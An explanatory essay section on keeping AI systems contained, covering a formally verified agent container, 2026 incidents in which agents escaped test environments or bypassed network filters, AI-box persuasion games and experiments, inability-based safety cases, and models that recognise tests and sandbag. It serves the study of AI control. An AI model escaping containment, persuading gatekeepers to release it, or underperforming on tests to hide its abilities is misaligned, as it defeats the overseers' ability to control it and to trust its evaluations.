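Moon and Varshney first describe a simplified container and prove that it never breaks the safety policy. They then prove that every step of a more detailed model matches a step of the simplified one, with the same action and a corresponding effect, so every run of the detailed model matches a run that obeys the policy. This is consistent with the result that no procedure can judge every program, because the proof concerns one small program written to be checkable.

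Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework, and verified the loop that carries out the AI's requests. The interface has four types of action. The policy lets the AI read files only inside one folder, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny also translates the verified code into the Python program that runs. When Moon and Varshney tested this program with both permitted and forbidden requests, it recorded only permitted effects.

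Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. Moon and Varshney ran this process four times on two example applications, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program.

The second application's data, however, did not match the template that Moon and Varshney had supplied for safety rules. When the language model had access to the application's code, it left the unmatched part of the template empty. This made the rule about that part trivially true, just as a rule that every visitor in the logbook must have a pass is never broken if the logbook is empty. Although the rule protected nothing, the specification passed all three automatic quality checks and the proof checker.

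### What replaces the capability premise

The proof makes no assumption about the AI's capabilities, but it covers only effects that go through the modelled interface, a condition Moon and Varshney call "effect exclusivity". Their model leaves out timing, side channels, faulty hardware, and bugs in Python or the operating system. They mention a recently disclosed Linux flaw that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. They recommend running the verified container inside an ordinary sandbox, which restricts what a program can do on its computer.

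Inside the interface, then, people need to know that the model matches the real machine, but not how capable the AI is. Suppose the policy allows the AI to read any file in a project folder, and the model identifies each file by its name. If one item in the folder is a shortcut to a file elsewhere, a request for it can satisfy the rule in the model and still return data from outside the folder. The proof would be correct, but the real machine would do something that the model does not represent.

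Moon and Varshney argue that the match between model and machine does not weaken as AI improves, because it is a property of ordinary software. This is true of the match itself, but a more capable system is more likely to find any mismatch. If there is one harmful mismatch, a weak system might have a one-in-a-million chance of stumbling on it during a year of use, while a strong system that searches for it might have an even chance. The second deployment is far more dangerous, even though the same proof applies to both. A safety argument for everything outside the interface therefore still needs either an upper bound on the system's skill at finding flaws or a reason to think it will not look for them.

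The strength of the proof's guarantee also depends on which actions the framework permits. The proof rules out a great deal when the AI is limited to four narrow types of action, but if the AI may run any command on the computer, the proof can guarantee only that it runs commands.

### Test environments that leaked

In 2026, two developers disclosed that AI systems had reached outside computers from environments meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that the company's agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the barrier around them had not worked as intended. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the same incident and reported in August that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved board, so the list of channels was also incomplete.

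Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The assumption about channels appears to have failed in those cases, because the test environments left a route to real systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. A software barrier failed later that month, when an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

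A proof like Moon and Varshney's covers a small container and assumes that no other route exists. These incidents don't refute the proof, but they show that its assumption can be false in a well-funded laboratory, with systems far weaker than the ones early work on oracles had in mind. Even a system with modest skills may use an open connection that its builders don't know about.

### The people who hold the key

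A verified container can guarantee that a message goes only to the operator, but not what he does after reading it. Moon and Varshney say their method doesn't cover truthfulness or manipulation. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a superintelligent oracle could offer a world without poverty or disease, so a gatekeeper's altruism would be no defence. It could also guess each person's weaknesses and tailor its arguments to them.

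The paper's evidence that people are vulnerable comes from a series of informal games in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and another person played the gatekeeper, who could let the AI out simply by agreeing to. The players agreed in advance only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky offered Nathan Russell $10 in March 2002, and David McFadzean $20 that July, to keep the AI in, but both let it out. According to *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article, Yudkowsky later played three more games and lost two of them.

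Three wins in five games is very little evidence. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, the true release rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and these gatekeepers had chosen to play. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, an email written after the second game, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that he kept the conversations secret partly to stop readers from deciding that the same argument wouldn't have worked on them. That is a fair point about overconfidence, but secrecy also prevents anyone else from examining what persuaded the gatekeepers or checking whether those arguments would matter outside a game.

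Other people have played since. Tuxedage reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the later rules. The AI player can't offer real bribes or threaten real harm, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the full two hours. Players choose whether to publish their results, so nobody can work out a success rate from these reports.

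The last rule matters more than it seems to. A reader quoted in *shut up and do the impossible* said that he could type "No" every few minutes while looking at other web pages. The rules are meant to prevent this, but a real gatekeeper could do it or leave the room. But a real AI might be far more persuasive than a human player. A comment under *AI box*, an online discussion of the game, adds that it might also escape by means other than persuasion.

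### Measured persuasion

There is now much better evidence about persuasion, though not about gatekeepers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person.

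The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers. All three groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
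| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

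In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The AI therefore changed what people did as well as what they said, although the stakes were tiny.

The most useful result for someone designing a box is that the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. The AI normally replied in under a second, with an average of 294 words, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limit, the number of checkable factual claims it made in each conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and accurate claims worked no better than inaccurate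 ones. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* had suggested limiting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" to slow down any attempt at manipulation. The experiment tested a much milder limit and supports the general idea for current models, but the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

The result also suggests that current AI systems do not persuade mainly by discovering each person's weaknesses. Evidence on that method is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, which found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found only small effects. A future system might rely much more on tailored arguments, and a word limit might then be less effective.

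Gatekeepers may not be able to tell when an AI is misleading them. In the experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's average effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would do little to make a box safer, because an AI would need to persuade a gatekeeper only once, and only for long enough to be let out.

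### What neither kind of test covers

Neither the games nor the experiments tested a capable AI against a trained gatekeeper with a real system to guard. In the games, humans played the AI, and letting it out had no consequences. In the experiments, participants had not been told to resist persuasion and lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. People told the AI what to argue for, so the results do not show whether it would try to persuade anyone to release it. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, while a real gatekeeper might talk to the same system every day for a year.

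Someone who has promised never to open the box may be much harder to persuade than someone with a mild opinion about a tax. But an AI that talks to gatekeepers for years has many more chances to persuade them than it would in a single 14-minute conversation. Suppose the chance that a gatekeeper opens the box is only one in 1,000 on each shift. Over 1,000 shifts, the chance that somebody opens it is about 63%. If two gatekeepers have to agree, and each decides independently, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If the same argument would convince both of them, the second gatekeeper adds no protection.

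## Measuring capabilities instead of assuming them

The one-in-1,000 chance that a gatekeeper opens the box on a given shift is an invented number. A real safety argument needs evidence for its numbers, and the obvious way to get it is to test the system. The measured-capability assumption is that the system is as capable as the tests show, plus a margin.

Developers usually present such tests as part of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Some safety cases rely on an inability argument.

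### The steps of an inability argument

Clymer and colleagues divide the inability argument into six claims:

1. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, has listed the ways in which the system or its users could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for the real thing. A system that can't do the proxy task can't carry out the corresponding attack.
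3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which here means extra training on examples of people doing them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out any relevant ability that the system has.
5. The system will remain incapable for as long as people use it, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding attacks as the users and the system itself.

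Suppose a laboratory wants to connect an oracle to its office network, and the red team fears that the oracle could steal a more powerful model from a server. In one of the proxy tasks from Clymer and colleagues, the AI gets a list of relevant information and has to find weaknesses in a login system. If the oracle can't find them with this help, it probably can't find them without it.

Only the third claim is a test result, and the others can be false even if the test is perfect. Fine-tuning might not bring out an ability if there are too few examples, if the training goes wrong, or if the system would do the task differently from the people in the examples. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence of inability, because reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the system already tries. The fifth claim could become false if a system kept learning while in use.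 After hundreds of conversations with biology professors, it might work out steps in making a weapon that it didn't know when the developers tested it.

The sixth claim is hard to defend because of scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in stages. Better scaffolding can make the same model much more capable, and no red team will find the best version for every task. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If a system can't exploit a known flaw on a practice machine, it is probably far from being able to attack a real company by itself.

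Clymer and colleagues thought that developers could run such tests without much new research, but rated the method weak on scalability because very useful systems tend to have dangerous abilities too. If the argument relies on a box, the red team looks for attacks that work despite the box, and the proxy tasks measure the model's ability to defeat it. This version also requires developers to keep the model's parameters secure, since the box doesn't restrict a stolen copy.

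### Safety cases in 2026

More recent work still includes inability arguments but relies on them less. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat "the model cannot do this" as one of several kinds of claim a safety case can include. They point out that engineers specify what an aircraft part will do before they build it, while AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training. A safety case for AI therefore needs continual updating. The owner of an application may not even know when to update its safety case, because the model's supplier can change the model without notice.

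In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that unexpected complexity at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The technical measures are alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. All three are precautions for a model that might be able to cause harm. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, but not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

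OpenAI's agreement with the evaluation group Apollo Research that November had a similar emphasis. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards, whether strong tests can make them do so, whether they have tried to during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. None of these is a claim that the models are too weak to succeed. Clymer and colleagues had predicted this change, expecting developers to rely first on inability, then on control, and later on evidence that a system can be trusted despite its abilities.

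The change does not remove the need to know what a system can do, because containment works only against systems that can't break it and monitoring only against systems that can't evade it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomed OpenAI's list of precautions but doubted it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because it depends on people listing the risks.

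### Why a failed attempt is weak evidence

An argument that an AI is safe because it can't do something harmful needs an upper bound on the AI's capabilities, but tests directly provide only lower bounds. A model that breaks into a test network can do at least that, while a failure shows only that the model didn't succeed in those attempts, with those tools and in that amount of time.

Even repeating the same test can miss a dangerous capability. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking out of a box on each attempt. Developers who test it 12 times have a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of seeing no successes. But if the model then makes 100 attempts in use, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%.

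Developers try to close the gap by working hard to get the best possible performance from the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares AI companies' policies, found that they call for evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. However, thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers can find everything that internet users will find after a release. Developers therefore have to extrapolate beyond their own results and set lower thresholds to allow for what testers miss.

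This objection is strongest for a model that millions of people can use and modify. People have far fewer opportunities to improve an oracle with one operator, fixed software and limited computing time. The oracle's developers could test it with much more time and better tools than it will have in use, and that difference would provide part of the margin.

### Two simulated companies

Tests of hacking ability show how quickly a measured limit on AI capabilities can go out of date. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have solved the hardest of them, which has stronger defences and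 no deliberately planted way in.

The models started with access to the network but no login details, and had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research part of the company. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

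The institute spent five months building the network and wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The five hours in the title refers to the fastest run.

The test conditions make it difficult to say exactly what the models can do:

| Test condition | Likely effect on the models' task |
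|---|---|
| No people or AI systems responded to the attack | Easier |
| Some Windows security features were off | Easier |
| The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Easier |
| A router error let the models reach internal services from the start | Easier |
| The models had no internet access | Harder |
| Nobody guided them, and better scaffolding or a bigger budget might have helped | Harder |

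The institute had also disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with attacks, which is right when measuring ability because a refusal can look like an inability. The institute described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for the network as tested, but because of the router error, the results don't show that either model could have broken into a correctly configured network from outside. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

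GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have been misleading evidence of the most its successors could do. A modest improvement in each step can take a long attack from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding. In a 32-step attack where every step must succeed, a model that completes each step 90% of the time completes the attack only 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack 72% of the time. This is a good reason to measure the steps separately, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, because the improvement from 90% to 99% may be visible before anyone sees a complete attack. Measuring them separately is harder when the test has no planned route, since nobody knows the steps in advance.

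### Models that recognise tests

Tests can also underestimate a model that recognises them and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Earlier work found that some models could tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers have since measured how often this happens, and the results suggest that recognition affects behaviour in a less obvious way than people had feared.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did so less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, their written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real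 ones.

The models' beliefs about the test's purpose mattered more. They respected the warning in 61.3% of the attempts where they guessed the purpose correctly. When they thought the test was checking whether they would resist malicious instructions, they respected the warning in only 22.8% of attempts, presumably because it then looked suspicious. In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Its score rose when they told it the correct purpose and fell when they told it the wrong one.

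The researchers studied only six models, and could match test cases to real ones only approximately. They also measured what the models chose to do, so the results don't show how often models hide an ability. But a test of hacking skill could go wrong in a similar way. If a model infers that the examiners want restraint, it might stop at the first security barrier, and the examiners might conclude that it can't get past one.

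The figures count only recognition that the models put into words, so these rates are lower bounds too. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further progress. They also recommend hiding the model's written reasoning from automatic graders. Otherwise, training might teach the model to leave out incriminating remarks, and the measured rate could fall even if the model still recognised every test.

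The problem is likely to get worse as models improve. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explained that more capable models are better at noticing made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. Newer models may therefore recognize a test that earlier ones found realistic. Using real tasks doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may still notice mistakes in the simulated tools' replies.

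This makes the inability argument partly circular. Suppose an oracle does badly on a test of persuasion. To conclude that it is unpersuasive, the analyst needs to know that it isn't hiding its skill. She could show this most easily by proving that it can't recognise tests or plan around them, but she would need tests for those abilities too.

Fine-tuning can help detect deliberate underperformance in systems of limited ability. It adjusts the model's parameters towards successful performance, so a model that was choosing to do badly should improve quickly. Clymer and colleagues note that a sufficiently advanced system might resist this training to hide what it can do. The method is therefore most convincing for systems with little knowledge of their own situation, such as a forecasting program trained only on river levels.

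### How long a margin lasts

Even an accurate bound may not last long if developers keep replacing the model. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of these tasks involve software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

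Estimates of the doubling time vary. METR's January figures gave 89 days for models since 2024, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, one that requires success 80% of the time.

If the horizon is *H*₀ today and doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it is

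*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*).

Let *L* be the horizon at which the harm becomes possible. The margin is *m* = *L*/*H*₀, and it lasts for

*t* = *D* × log₂(*m*).

Suppose the best model suitable for a particular box has a horizon of 2 hours, and breaking out would require a horizon of 16 hours. That eightfold margin is three doublings, so it lasts 21 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, 12 months if it doubles every four months, and less than nine months if it doubles every 89 days. Even a 64-fold margin lasts only two years at the four-month rate.

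The remaining time is shorter still if the test understates what the model can do. If better scaffolding would multiply the measured horizon by *g*, the remaining time is *D* × log₂(*m*/*g*). With an eightfold margin and a four-month doubling time, scaffolding that doubles the horizon reduces the remaining time from 12 months to eight. If it multiplies the horizon by eight, there was never any margin. Small measurement errors matter much less. In March 2026, METR corrected its method and reduced some recent horizons by up to 20%. With the same doubling time, a 20% reduction would add only about 1.3 months.

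The formula describes progress from one model to the next. An unchanged oracle does not double its horizon every four months, although people may find better ways to use it. The 12 months therefore apply to a laboratory that keeps the same box but regularly puts the latest model inside. A laboratory that keeps the same oracle can rely on its measurements for longer, but the oracle will fall behind newer ones.

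### What task length leaves out

A system's time horizon on software tasks is only a rough measure of its ability to defeat a box. A system like the "talker" would score low but still be dangerous in a box whose weak point is the operator.

The 50% success rate is also the wrong standard for a barrier that must hold every time. Suppose two models both have a horizon of four hours, but the first succeeds at a 16-hour task once in five attempts and the second once in a thousand. The first is far more likely to escape a box that takes 16 hours to defeat, even though their scores are the same. If the box runs many copies of the model, even the second may get enough attempts to escape.

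It is also unclear how to express the strength of a box in hours. A flaw might take an expert a month to find but ten minutes to use once somebody has described it. A time horizon measured on METR's tasks could also greatly overstate the danger of an oracle that can print only one number. Those tasks let the models use a computer, while the oracle may have no way to use its programming skill.

Testing the actual box is more informative than inferring whether it will hold from the length of the software tasks a model can complete. OpenAI's guidelines propose attacking the test environments with versions of the model saved during training, then closing any gaps the attacks reveal. This directly measures whether those versions can get out. The result is still only a lower bound on the final model's ability to escape, because the final model may be better at finding gaps.

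### The case for measured bounds

Measured bounds are attractive mainly because they allow useful designs. If a flood-forecasting oracle performs no better at persuasion than a weather table, even after fine-tuning, its developers can reasonably let it explain a forecast in several paragraphs. If they assumed unlimited capability, they would have to worry about every word, and might restrict the oracle to a single number that an engineer couldn't check.

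Measured bounds also let people test a safety argument against evidence. Lee and colleagues observe that people often discuss AI risks before any harm has occurred, with little data on how serious it would be. They think explicit claims, evidence and comparisons make such discussions more consistent. The institute's prediction about the simulated company was wrong, but people found out quickly because the prediction was specific and the institute tested it. An argument that assumes unlimited capability can't be wrong about a system's limits, but it also can't show that one system is much less dangerous than another.

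Critics reply that a bound may stop holding before anyone notices. Yudkowsky's Omni Test reflects his doubt that anyone can be confident about the limits of an advanced system. There is some evidence that abilities can improve suddenly. For example, language models' ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt seems to have emerged fully within a fivefold increase in training computation. The formula for how long a margin lasts assumes steady growth, so it does not account for a jump that uses up the whole margin between two tests.

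Both sides can be right about different systems. A large measured margin is good evidence of safety for a specialised oracle that its developers leave unchanged. But the critics have the better argument about a general-purpose model whose successor arrives within months, at least where the harm depends on hacking. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that tests strongly suggested AI systems could not escape to an unmonitored server. After the results on simulated networks and the real breaches of test environments in 2026, nobody can simply assume this about the strongest models.

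### Testing again before the margin runs out

The usual remedy is to decide in advance what will trigger new tests. METR found that companies' policies typically require tests during training, before release and afterwards. A trigger can be a date, an increase in training computation, a capability score, or a change such as giving the model new tools.

OpenAI's 2026 governance framework combines several of these, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The company reassesses at least every six months whether its safety reports need updating. It must also update them if a model's capabilities change materially or if connecting it to other software raises the risk. If capabilities double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between reviews six months apart, so the margin at each review has to be larger than that.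 With METR's 89-day doubling time, the margin has to be more than fourfold.

Date-based triggers also require suitable tests to be ready on time. The simulated company took five months to build, during which capabilities would grow about 2.4-fold at the four-month doubling rate. A laboratory that waits for a model to pass one test before designing the next may not have the new test ready in time.

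A trigger based on capability avoids guessing the rate of progress, but somebody has to choose what to measure. In a later proposal, OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross a capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability were one in four, its perplexity would be 4.

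OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at planning an attack without crossing the threshold. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity may still be a useful warning that a new model needs testing, but a small change in perplexity is poor evidence that an old bound still holds.

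These triggers all depend on people being able to act on a bad result. If a developer has published a model's parameters, it can't withdraw every copy. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy technology chief, cites estimates that openly available models lag the most advanced ones by four to six months. He expects open models to have hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. An inability argument for an open model has to allow for everything that people might later do with it.

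The new test must also be safe to run. To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers have to give it tools, time and something to attack. Several of the 2026 isolation failures happened in this kind of evaluation. A laboratory testing a stronger model therefore needs a box that can hold it before anyone knows what it can do.
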